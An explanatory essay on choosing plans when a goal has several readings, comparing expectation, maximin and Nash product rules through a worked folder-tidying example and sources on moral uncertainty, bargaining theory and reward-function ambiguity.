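# Acting on a goal that can be read in several ways: expectations, maximin and Nash products compared

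## What does it mean to act on a goal that has several readings?

A request, an instruction or a written objective often fits more than one goal, and whoever carries it out usually has to start before finding out which one the speaker meant. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "tidy the shared folder". The manager may want to free disk space, in which case the assistant should delete old drafts. Or the manager may want new colleagues to find the current version of each document, which calls for clear names and subfolders and makes the old drafts mostly irrelevant. Or the manager may want a complete record for an auditor who is coming next week, in which case deleting a draft is about the worst thing the assistant could do. All three goals are ordinary, and the plan that serves the first would defeat the third. The assistant could ask, and often should, but the manager may be unreachable.

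Several fields study this problem under different names. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Bargaining theorists ask which agreement parties with different aims should reach, and computer scientists worry about machines that pursue a badly written reward function. Three rules for choosing a plan recur in this work. The expectation rule picks the plan with the highest average score across the possible goals, weighting each goal by its probability. The maximin rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. The Nash product rule, named after John Nash, measures a plan's gain under each goal from some starting point, adjusts the gains for probability, and multiplies them. It picks the plan with the largest product.

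### When the words describe the wrong thing

The manager knows what a tidy folder would be like, but sometimes a speaker does not know what their words refer to, or has a mistaken picture of it. Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines meeting an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could explain that "soul" does not name what the altruist really cares about, then introduce theories of welfare and of moral patienthood (the standing of a being whose interests count morally). Jozdien doubts that the altruist would stay for the explanation. The helper could instead answer "yes" or "no" to what the altruist was trying to ask, and correct the altruist's concepts later if more questions follow. If the altruist cares about whether animals can suffer, a "yes" may guide them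 well even if animals do not have souls.

Much depends on that "if". A commenter under the post objected that moral patienthood is about as confused an idea as the soul, because explaining it leads to suffering, then to felt qualities of experience, and then no further. On this view, the helper has replaced one doubtful reading with another. Others in the thread replied that science has removed many large misconceptions since the 18th century, and that a language model trained on human text captures what people mean even by words that refer to nothing, such as "vampire" and "unicorn". I think the point about language models is right but limited.

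 But a model can know everything people believe about souls and still have to decide which question to answer in their place.

*The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay on the same theme, has a starker case, in which a person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. What should a helper do if there are no ghosts? According to the essay, the difficulty arises because people value things in their own picture of the world. They infer most of these things rather than observe them, and some may not exist outside the picture. Behaviour does not always reveal what a person values either, since someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect. Several readings can therefore fit everything a person has said and done.

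Jozdien is concerned that a machine's goal can gain new readings after the machine has begun acting on it. A trained system represents things only as finely as its training task requires, so its internal concept of, say, "what the user intends" may be vague. If engineers direct the system at that concept, it will probably do the right things for a while. But as the system learns finer distinctions, the concept can split into several sharper ones, and the original instruction doesn't specify which to pursue.

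### Uncertainty about results and uncertainty about aims

A person can doubt a plan without doubting its goal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) starts with a walker, Alice, who packs waterproofs on a day when it turns out not to rain. The bulky clothes were a nuisance, so in one sense Alice chose wrongly, but the choice may still have been a good one given how likely rain was and how much Alice dislikes getting wet. Alice knows what she wants but doesn't know the weather. A person deciding whether to eat meat, by contrast, could know every relevant fact about farming and still be unsure whether eating meat is permissible.

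The assistant is unsure about both results and aims. It can look at the nightly backup to find out whether it works, but checking the backup won't show whether the manager wanted the drafts kept.

Under expected utility, the standard theory of choice when results are uncertain, an agent weights the value of each possible result by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The expectation rule treats uncertainty about aims in the same way. Philosophers dispute the analogy, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that no theory of choice under moral uncertainty is widely accepted. One obstacle is that two moral theories, or two readings of a request, may have no common unit of value, whereas Alice can compare staying dry with carrying a heavy bag on her own scale.

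### The basic terms

A reading is one complete interpretation of the stated goal, written as a function that scores outcomes. "The manager wants disk space" becomes a reading only once it assigns a score to every state the folder could end up in, including empty, which a careless version would rank first. When a plan's results are uncertain, its score under a reading is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same assumption about moral theories and concede that it excludes some of them.

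A credence is the actor's probability that a reading is the intended one. An assistant who has just seen a "disk almost full" warning might put 60% on disk space, 30% on easy searching and 10% on the audit.

A plan is a course of action, and a policy is a plan with branches, such as "delete drafts older than a year, unless a contract refers to them". In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a single agent that acts on behalf of several people. They define a policy more exactly, as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. They also let the agent choose between policies at random at the start. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, the mixture's score under each reading is halfway between the two policies' scores.

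The default is the outcome from which the actor measures gains. For the assistant it might be the folder as it stands. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point, because in a real negotiation it is what the parties get if the talks fail. Moral theories do not hold talks, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who treat them as bargaining parties, say that the bargaining is "only metaphorical". They therefore have to pick a default, and they list several candidates:

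- the outcome of doing nothing;
- an imaginary point that combines the lowest score available under each theory, which perhaps no single option would produce;
- a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

A Pareto improvement is a change that raises the score under at least one reading without lowering it under any other. For example, deleting the temporary files left by a crashed program frees disk space without making the new colleagues or the auditor worse off.

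The Pareto frontier consists of the plans on which no Pareto improvement is possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories and three options. Option A scores 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 under both. A coin toss between A and C has an expected score of 0.5 under each theory, so it is not on the frontier, because switching to B is a Pareto improvement. A, B and C are all on the frontier, because switching from any one of them to another lowers the score under one of the theories. The frontier rules out wasteful plans, and the three rules are ways of choosing among the rest.

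### A list of readings, with and without credences

The maximin rule needs only a list of readings and the scores under each, while the expectation and Nash product rules also need credences. An assistant with no idea how likely an audit is can still work out how deleting the drafts would affect one. Researchers in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for worst cases, call the list of readings an uncertainty set. Maximin's result depends heavily on what goes on this list, because the rule treats a one-in-a-million reading the same as the most probable one and ignores any reading left off.

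A simpler policy for someone who has credences is to act on the most likely reading and ignore the rest. Philosophers call the moral version of this "my favourite theory", and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two problems with it. The first is that it ignores the stakes. With credences of 51% in one theory and 49% in another, it accepts an enormous loss under the second for a slight gain under the first. The second problem is that it depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 60% in the disk-space reading and 40% in the audit reading, then notices that the disk-space reading has two versions with no relevant difference between them, and gives each 30%. The policy now favours the audit reading, although the assistant has learned nothing about the manager.

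The Nash product rule avoids this second defect. It raises each reading's gain to the power of that reading's credence, and since $x^{0.3} \times x^{0.3} = x^{0.6}$, splitting a reading into identical copies leaves the product unchanged. Such a split also leaves averages and the lowest score on a list unchanged.

### One speaker or several people

Much of the relevant mathematics comes from work on groups, where the different scores belong to different people. Critch and Russell show why it carries over. Their agent acts for two people, Alice and Bob, with utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$. Every policy on the Pareto frontier, they prove, maximises a weighted sum

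$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some weights that add up to 1, where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. (The converse needs both weights to be above zero. If Bob's weight is zero, a plan that is needlessly bad for Bob can tie for first place.) They then reinterpret the weights as probabilities. Imagine a coin that lands heads with probability $w_1$. On heads the agent faces Alice's version of the problem, on tails Bob's, and the agent does not see how the coin fell. Its expected score is exactly the sum above. So, if everyone agrees about the facts, a machine that gives Alice's wishes a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4 faces the same calculation as a machine that serves one person and is 60% sure that this person wants what Alice wants.

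The calculations are the same for people and for readings, but every person counts, while only one reading is the intended one. If an agent gives Alice a whole cake, Bob goes without. If the assistant clears the disk and the manager wanted a clear disk, nobody suffers from the plan's terrible score under the audit reading. An argument for the maximin rule or the Nash product rule that rests on fairness, the idea that no one should end up with too little, therefore does not automatically transfer from people to readings. Caution may still favour those rules when there is a single speaker, but that argument needs its own justification.

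Beliefs complicate the parallel too. In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake cannot carry out this policy, because the weight has to shift towards the person who predicted better. An assistant weighing readings has only one set of beliefs about the folder, so fixed weights suit it better than they suit many groups. The altruist falls between these cases, because a question about souls also involves the altruist's own beliefs about the world.

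### Maximin or a sum of logarithms

The comments under *The Pointer Resolution Problem* contain a short exchange that sets two of the rules against each other. A commenter asked whether a machine could apply maximin to all possible reinterpretations of its alignment target, meaning the goal that its designers are trying to give it. A reply proposed an alternative. If the possible targets are $T_1, \dots, T_N$, the machine could maximise

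$$\log(T_1) + \dots + \log(T_N),$$

or use some other function with sharply diminishing returns in place of the logarithm. Under a logarithm, going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 50 to 100, so improvements matter most where the score is low, but an improvement anywhere still adds something. The reply gave this as the advantage: the machine would go on making Pareto improvements, where a maximin machine would often be indifferent to them. Its writer called it a fun idea, and thought it had come indirectly from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety.

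A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this is close to the Nash product rule. But the formula has no credences, so every target gets equal weight and listing the same one twice doubles its influence. It also has no default, although the scores must be measured from some starting point because the logarithm only accepts positive numbers. In another comment, a reader responded to the proposal by cheering for "geometric rationality", the title of a series by Scott Garrabrant that *unpacking geometric rationality* tries to restate in simpler steps.

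The proposal itself expresses doubt that it would matter in practice, because any uncertainty about the target would quickly multiply into more possibilities than a machine could track. According to the supportive comment, ordinary planning problems already involve exponentially many plans, and capable agents cope. This only partly answers the worry about the number of readings, because an agent that is good at searching through plans may still have to score each one under every reading.

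## What do the three rules compute, and when do they disagree?

Suppose the assistant has worked out how well three plans for the shared folder would serve each of the manager's possible goals. "Delete" removes outdated files. "Archive" moves them to a subfolder, leaving only current versions in view. "Label" leaves every file in place but gives it a clear name and a note saying whether it is a draft. The scores below are gains over doing nothing. Delete gains a little even under the audit reading because the nightly backup works in this version of the example, so the auditor has a shorter folder to read and can still recover any missing draft.

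| Reading | Credence | Delete | Archive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: remove outdated files | 0.6 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| R2: make files easy to find | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| R3: keep records auditable | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each plan is the best of the three under one reading, so no switch between them is a Pareto improvement. In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the credence in reading $i$, and $g_i(a)$ is plan $a$'s gain under that reading, meaning its score minus the default's.

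### Three answers from one table

The expectation rule chooses the plan with the largest value of

$$\sum_i p_i\, g_i(a).$$

- Delete: $0.6\times10 + 0.3\times1 + 0.1\times2 = 6.5$
- Archive: $0.6\times7 + 0.3\times5 + 0.1\times3 = 6.0$
- Label: $0.6\times4 + 0.3\times4 + 0.1\times4 = 4.0$

Delete wins. The sum makes sense only if a point under R1 is worth as much as a point under R2, which is a substantial assumption.

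The maximin rule chooses the plan with the largest value of

$$\min_i\, g_i(a).$$

Under maximin, Label wins because its lowest gain is 4, compared with 3 for Archive and 1 for Delete. Label would still win if the assistant were 99% sure of R1. Computer scientists often call maximin "minimax". The Alignment Forum post *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* uses that name for maximising the minimum expected utility when the utility function is unknown.

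The Nash product rule chooses the plan with the largest value of

$$\prod_i g_i(a)^{\,p_i}.$$

- Delete: $10^{0.6}\times1^{0.3}\times2^{0.1} \approx 3.981\times1\times1.072 \approx 4.27$
- Archive: $7^{0.6}\times5^{0.3}\times3^{0.1} \approx 3.214\times1.621\times1.116 \approx 5.81$
- Label: $4^{0.6}\times4^{0.3}\times4^{0.1} = 4.00$

Archive wins by a wide margin. The rule considers only plans that do at least as well as the default under every reading, and a gain of exactly zero under any reading makes the product zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which deals with people rather than readings, gives a similar reason to start with a plain sum, because one person with zero welfare makes both the product and the minimum zero, however well everyone else does.

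Letting the assistant randomize between plans would not change any of these choices, but changing the credences can. If R2 stays three times as probable as R3, the expectation rule and the Nash product rule both choose Archive when the credence in R1 is below 0.52, and both choose Delete when it is above about 0.79. They disagree only in between, where the assistant thinks that R1 is probably right but has real doubts. The maximin rule chooses Label throughout.

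### Why the product leads to compromise

Taking logarithms turns the weighted product into a weighted sum:

$$\log \prod_i g_i(a)^{\,p_i} = \sum_i p_i \log g_i(a).$$

A larger product has a larger logarithm, so the Nash product rule ranks the plans in the same order as the expectation rule applied to the logarithms of the gains. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines Nash welfare in this logarithmic form, with a distribution of voters in place of the folder example's credences. With natural logarithms, the totals are 1.451 for Delete, 1.760 for Archive and 1.386 for Label.

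The effect is easiest to see in the switch from Delete to Archive, which costs 3 points under R1, and brings 4 under R2 and 1 under R3. The expectation rule weights these changes by credence:

$$0.6\times(-3) + 0.3\times4 + 0.1\times1 = -0.5,$$

and rejects the switch. Under the Nash product rule only the ratios count. The gain under R1 falls to 70% of what it was, the gain under R2 grows fivefold, and the gain under R3 grows by half:

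$$0.6\log 0.7 + 0.3\log 5 + 0.1\log 1.5 \approx -0.214 + 0.483 + 0.041 = 0.31.$$

The switch is now worth making. The logarithm's diminishing returns favour plans that do fairly well under every probable reading.

Nash products also break ties that an average leaves open. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares gains of 4 and 4 for two bargainers with gains of 2 and 6. Both pairs total 8, but their products are 16 and 12. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) criticizes the arithmetic mean for giving balanced and lopsided results the same score whenever their totals match.

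The logarithm makes the Nash rule cautious only about differences between readings, though, because the rule averages a plan's possible results under each reading before taking the logarithm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally credible moral theories and an event with a 50% chance of happening. One act scores 2 and 1 under the two theories if the event happens, and 1 and 2 if it doesn't. Another act scores 2 and 1 either way. The overall average is 1.5 for both acts, so the expectation rule is indifferent. But the first act has an expected score of 1.5 under each theory, while the second has 2 under one and 1 under the other. Their Nash products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the Nash rule prefers the first act.

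The Nash product rule is cautious only about which goal the manager had in mind, and not about risks that both theories assess in the same way. Suppose an act is equally likely to have a superb result or a terrible one, and the theories agree about which is which. The rule treats this act as no riskier than one that is certain to land halfway between. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule. It matters for the assistant too, because the rule adds no special caution when the backup may be broken.

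### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from a product. The paper considers two people who can both gain by cooperating, are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences, and asks how much each should expect to get. Nash laid down conditions that any reasonable answer should meet, then proved that only one answer meets them. In the modern form that Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, give, there are four:

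- Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for both parties than the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if the parties could swap places without changing the set of possible gains, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: choosing a different zero point or unit for either party's scores does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains available, it is still the choice.

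Nash did not list scale invariance as an assumption because it was already part of the paper's notion of utility, which represents only the order of preferences and the attitude to gambles. Nash also assumed that the parties can agree to toss a coin to choose between any two outcomes. This makes the set of possible gains convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

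The proof is short. Measure gains from the point of no agreement and find the available point where the product of the two gains is largest. By scale invariance, the units can be chosen so that this point is $(1, 1)$. Now suppose that some other available point $(a, b)$ had a total above 2. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it would give the product

$$\bigl(1+t(a-1)\bigr)\bigl(1+t(b-1)\bigr) = 1 + t(a+b-2) + t^2(a-1)(b-1).$$

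For small enough $t$ the last term is negligible, so the product would exceed 1. This contradicts the choice of $(1, 1)$ as the maximum, so every available point has a total of at most 2.

Next, we draw a large square that contains all the available points, has one side along the line where the gains total 2, and looks the same when the parties swap places. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains, and Pareto optimality would require the best such point, which is $(1, 1)$. That point is still available when we remove the points that were not originally available, so it remains the choice by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

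Choosing the highest total or the highest minimum also satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scale invariance distinguishes the product from these two rules, because recording one party's gains in cents instead of dollars can change which option has the highest total or the highest minimum, but not which has the highest product.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter a handful of goods but have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of the gains would leave it with Bill, for gains of 14 and 4. Giving it to Jack lowers the sum from 18 to 17 but raises the product from 56 to 60. Under the maximin rule, Jack gains even more. If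 the deal can be randomized, he keeps the knife with probability 7/8, so that each of them expects to gain 6.75, even though the knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack.

The symmetry condition does not fit readings with unequal credences, because the assistant has a reason to favour R1 over R3. Harsanyi and Selten, and later Kalai (1977) in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that dropping the condition leaves a family of products in which each party's gain has its own exponent. This result does not show that the exponents should be the credences, but a condition from Anbarci and Sun does. It uses a lottery that lets the first party dictate the outcome with probability $\alpha$ and the second party with probability $1-\alpha$. If each party must do at least as well as it would in that lottery, and irrelevant alternatives must not matter, then the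 only possible rule is the product with exponents $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For readings, the lottery would pick a reading at random according to its credence and carry out the plan that is best under that reading. Someone who thinks every reading deserves at least that much has a reason to use credences as exponents, though, as with other appeals to fairness, it is not obvious that a mistaken reading deserves anything.

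### The shape of the frontier

When a goal has two readings, we can plot each plan as a point, with its gain under one reading on the horizontal axis and its gain under the other on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the upper right-hand edge of the available points. If the actor can choose between plans at random, this edge may be straight or bulge outwards. How far the rules disagree depends a great deal on which of these shapes it has.

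A straight frontier arises when there are only two basic options to mix. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away a fortune and has 60% credence in a moral theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens. Jane's other 40% is in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much good as deworming. If Jane gives $d$ per cent of the money to deworming, the result scores $100+4d$ under the first theory and $500-4d$ under the second. The average, weighted by credence, is

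$$0.6(100+4d) + 0.4(500-4d) = 260 + 0.8d.$$

This rises up to $d=100$, so the expectation rule gives everything to deworming. It would do the same with a credence of 51% in the first theory, but with 49% it would give everything to soup kitchens. Whatever the credences, the maximin rule picks $d=50$, where the two scores are equal.

The Nash product rule needs a default from which to measure gains. One choice is the point that combines the worst available score under each theory, which is 100 for both. The gains are then $4d$ and $400-4d$, and the weighted product is largest at $d=60$, so Jane splits the money in proportion to credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with this default, the proportional split holds for any two options and two theories that rank them in opposite orders. If the default is instead giving away nothing, the product is largest at $d=65$.

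When the default is far worse than both options, the Nash product may not favour a compromise. Suppose two plans offer gains of $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, and the credence in the first reading is 0.6. The Nash product is then highest for the first plan alone, which the expectation rule also picks. The Nash rule would mix the plans only if the credence were between about 0.48 and 0.52. The difference between the plans is a small fraction of either gain, and the logarithm is almost linear over such a small range, so the Nash rule chooses almost as the expectation rule does.

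Kaczmarek and colleagues think that splitting the money in proportion is intuitively right, and they object that the expectation rule almost never recommends it. When scores rise in a straight line with spending, the Nash product rule ranks dividing the fortune 60/40 equal to tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If this doubt is justified, people may want to split for another reason, perhaps because each charity does less good with its last dollar than with its first. In that case the frontier isn't straight, and the expectation rule may recommend splitting too.

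The rules can agree when the frontier bulges outward. In the earlier example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options score $(1, 0)$, $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0, 1)$. If $p$ is the credence in the first theory, their average scores are $p$, 0.7 and $1-p$, so the expectation rule chooses the middle option when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the Nash product rule, with a default of zero under both theories, chooses the middle option over the same range, even if it can also choose mixtures of the options. The maximin rule also chooses the middle option.

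Outside that range they disagree again. At $p=0.8$ the expectation rule has switched entirely to the first theory's favourite. The Nash product rule randomises, choosing the favourite with probability 1/3 and the middle option with probability 2/3, and the favourite's probability increases gradually as $p$ rises. If the actor can't randomise, the Nash product rule selects the middle option unless the actor is certain of one theory, because each of the other options has a gain of zero under one theory.

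Cases with a good compromise may be common. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on two-player games, considered three measures of a good outcome: the sum of the players' payoffs, the lower payoff and the Nash product. It found that they "largely agree", so its main results use only the sum. An exception was Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In that game, the sum is often the same for mutual cooperation as for an outcome in which only one player gives way, while the lower payoff and the product are highest for mutual cooperation alone.

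Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found even less difference when training language models. Williams built separate reward models for principles such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and combined their scores in seven ways, including a weighted average, the minimum and an equally weighted Nash product. A stronger model then compared the answers of models trained with each combination, and the differences were indistinguishable from noise. But the trained models were small, and an average over many ordinary prompts would hide a few cases of sharp conflict. The folder table is such a case, because its best plan for R1 does almost nothing for R2.

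The frontier also changes shape when someone combines several decisions into one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is split equally between two moral theories. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under the first theory, the donation is much the more important choice and should go to reducing extinction risk. Killing one is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, killing is a grave wrong, and the homeless have a slightly stronger claim to the money.

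If Jenny treats the choices separately, each has two options and a straight frontier, so under the Nash product rule Jenny should toss a fair coin for each. If Jenny treats them as one choice among four combinations, letting the two die and funding work on extinction risk is an obvious compromise. In the paper's numbers, this compromise scores 9 under both theories, on a scale where each theory's best combination scores 10, while the two separate coin tosses have an expected score of 0 under both. Deciding one issue at a time therefore leads the Nash product rule to a result that both theories rank far below the compromise. The expectation rule reaches the compromise either way, provided the two issues don't affect each other's value.

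An assistant using the Nash product rule would therefore do better to plan the whole folder at once than to settle each file by its own weighted coin toss. But the folder is one task among many, and the manager's other requests also have several readings, so there is no natural limit to how many decisions the assistant should plan together.

### Listing the same reading twice

Splitting a reading into identical copies is harmless as long as the copies share its credence. The trouble starts when the actor has no credences and gives every reading on the list equal weight. In the folder table, the unweighted totals are 13 for Delete, 15 for Archive and 12 for Label, so Archive has the highest average. Now suppose the assistant lists R1 twice, once as "remove outdated files" and once as "get rid of old files". The totals become

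- Delete: $10+10+1+2 = 23$
- Archive: $7+7+5+3 = 22$
- Label: $4+4+4+4 = 16$

and Delete wins.

The unweighted product has the same weakness, as does the plain sum of logarithms that a forum commenter proposed for a machine with an uncertain target. It takes more copies to change the ranking here: Archive still has the higher product when R1 appears five times, but a sixth copy puts Delete ahead. Each copy acts as an extra share of credence, so if R1 appears twice and R2 once, the unweighted product ranks plans the same way as a weighted product with credences of two-thirds and one-third. Extra copies don't change the maximin ranking.

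Decision theorists met this problem in choices where the state of the world is unknown. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for such choices axiomatically and called the requirement that copies should not matter "column duplication", after the columns of a table of possible states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows how equal weighting violates this requirement. One option scores 8 and 2 in two states and another scores 1 and 7, so the first has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the second state is split into two copies, the averages become 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking.

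That looks like a good reason to give up equal weighting, but Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same defect. The argument, put in terms of readings, takes four steps:

1. With two readings, options scoring $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ are equally good, because they differ only in which reading gets the higher score.
2. If copies don't matter, splitting the second reading leaves them equally good, now as $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$.
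3. Add an option scoring $(2, 2, 1)$. It is as good as $(1, 2, 2)$, because they differ only by swapping the first and third readings.
4. So $(2, 1, 1)$ is as good as $(2, 2, 1)$. But the latter is better under one reading and worse under none.

Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up one of the assumptions behind it. The conclusion holds under the maximin rule, since both options have a lowest score of 1. Under other rules, copies matter, or adding an option can change how the existing ones compare.

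The argument fails at the third step if the readings have credences. If the original readings had a credence of 0.5 each, the two copies have 0.25 each. The first and third readings are then no longer equally probable, so swapping their scores makes a difference. This is a strong practical reason to attach even rough credences to a list of readings. The assistant still needs a basis for those credences, because giving every phrase on the list equal credence brings the problem back.

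Plans can also be duplicated. Once the scores and the default are fixed, adding a copy of a plan does not affect any of the three rules. But near-copies can distort the scores if the assistant learned them from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, discusses rewards learned this way, which can depend on how many nearly identical versions of an answer are in the sample.

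Exact copies are also rarer than readings that are merely similar. "Make files easy to find" might mean easy to find by searching or by browsing, and Archive might score 8 under one version and 2 under the other. If the two versions are equally likely, Archive's average score is 5, as in the table. Replacing R2 with the two versions leaves Archive's expectation at 6.0. Its Nash product falls from 5.81 to 5.44, because the logarithm penalises uneven scores, and its lowest score falls from 3 to 2. Under the expectation rule, the assistant can therefore merge similar readings without changing the result, provided it averages their scores correctly. Under the other two rules, a plan can look better because the assistant described the manager's possible goals less precisely.

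## How can scores from different readings be put on one scale?

The manager's request doesn't settle whether a point under R1 in the folder table is worth as much as a point under R3. The standard method for turning preferences into numbers, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, uses gambles. If a manager who wants outdated files gone would be just as happy with Archive as with a coin toss between Delete and Label, then Archive's score under R1 must lie halfway between the other two. Scores of 10 for Delete, 7 for Archive and 4 for Label fit this, but so do 1, 0.5 and 0, or 1,000, 700 and 400. The gambles show only how large one difference is compared with another under the same reading, so the zero and the unit have to be set some other way.

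The choice between readings can depend heavily on where their scales are set to agree. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives the example of someone unsure between two moral theories, one that values the average wellbeing of a population and one that values the total. If the two scales are set to agree about worlds containing a single person, then in a world of billions the stakes are enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view. This person will nearly always follow the total view, even if they think it is probably false. If the scales are set to agree at worlds of $10^{100}$ people instead, the average view nearly always wins.

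### Which rule needs what

If the assistant multiplies R3's scores by 10, Delete, Archive and Label get 20, 30 and 40, but the scores still represent the same preferences.

- Under the expectation rule, the totals become 8.3, 8.7 and 7.6, and the choice moves from Delete to Archive.
- Under the maximin rule, the lowest scores become 1, 5 and 4, and the choice moves from Label to Archive.
- Under the Nash product rule, every product grows by the same factor, $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$, and Archive stays ahead.

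With the expectation rule, scaling up a reading's scores has the same effect as raising its credence, as a commenter pointed out under *When Goodharting is optimal*, a blog post about averaging over uncertain reward functions. The weights on the original scores are now 0.6, 0.3 and 1, or 0.32, 0.16 and 0.53 when rescaled to add up to 1. An assistant that is 10% sure of the audit therefore acts as if it were 53% sure.

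Moving the zero of R3's scale can change the maximin rule's choice without changing the other two. If the assistant adds 2 to every score under R3, all three averages rise by 0.2, so Delete still has the highest average. The lowest scores become 1 for Delete, 5 for Archive and 4 for Label, so the maximin rule switches to Archive. The Nash product rule's choice stays the same because the default's score under R3 also rises by 2, leaving the gains unchanged.

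The expectation rule needs comparable units but not comparable zeros, and the maximin rule needs both. The Nash product rule needs only a default from which to measure gains. Measuring gains this way also gives the maximin rule its zeros, but the result then depends on which default the actor picked.

### Zero points for a worst-case planner

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with a simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design*. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer intended, and samples several candidates for the intended function. Under each candidate, a route's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The robot takes the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

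The way a programmer encodes those features is partly arbitrary. Let two actions have feature lists $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and let $w$ be a candidate's weights. If the programmer subtracts $\phi_2$ from every feature list, the second action scores zero under every candidate, and the first scores

$$w \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2).$$

Suppose each candidate reading's score for the second action, $\phi_2$, is subtracted from its scores for both actions. The second action then scores zero under every candidate, and the first scores $\phi_1 - \phi_2$, which is negative wherever the second action scored higher. A worst-case planner therefore picks the second action unless the first is at least as good under every candidate. Subtracting $\phi_1$ instead would favour the first action in the same way. Neither shift affects which action has the higher average over the candidates, because each changes both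 averages by the same amount.

The folder table has the same weakness. If the assistant scores each option relative to Delete, Archive gets −3, 4 and 1, Label gets −6, 3 and 2, and Delete wins with three zeros. If it scores them relative to Archive or Label instead, that option wins.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The start state. The robot's starting position scores zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly.
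- Training behaviour. The average features of the routes that the written reward produced in training score zero, so the robot falls back on something like what it did there.
- A log normaliser. From each candidate's scores the planner subtracts $\log \int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, taken over all possible routes $\xi$. This roughly corrects for how much reward is available under that candidate.

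When one plan scores far above the others under a reading, the log normaliser is close to that plan's score, so the corrected scores measure how far each plan falls short of the best. In the folder table, the worst shortfalls are about 4.3 for Delete, 3.1 for Archive and 6.1 for Label, so the maximin choice changes from Label to Archive.

Training behaviour worked best as the reference point in the robot tests. According to the paper, this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route, and the right reference point is likely to vary with the situation. That seems a sensible reading of a small, preliminary comparison. For the assistant, the equivalent would be how it tidied earlier folders with the manager's approval, which is a good fallback only if this folder is like those.

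### The default in the Nash product

The Nash product rule avoids comparing units, but the choice of default still affects how much each reading counts. Near a plan with a gain of $g_i$ under reading $i$, one more point under that reading adds about $p_i/g_i$ to the logarithm of the product. At Archive, with doing nothing as the default, this is 0.086 for R1, 0.060 for R2 and 0.033 for R3. If the default were 93 points worse under R1, Archive's gain there would be 100 and one more point under R1 would add only 0.006, a tenth as much as a point under R2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the effect in terms of bargaining, where a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position than one that would suffer badly without it.

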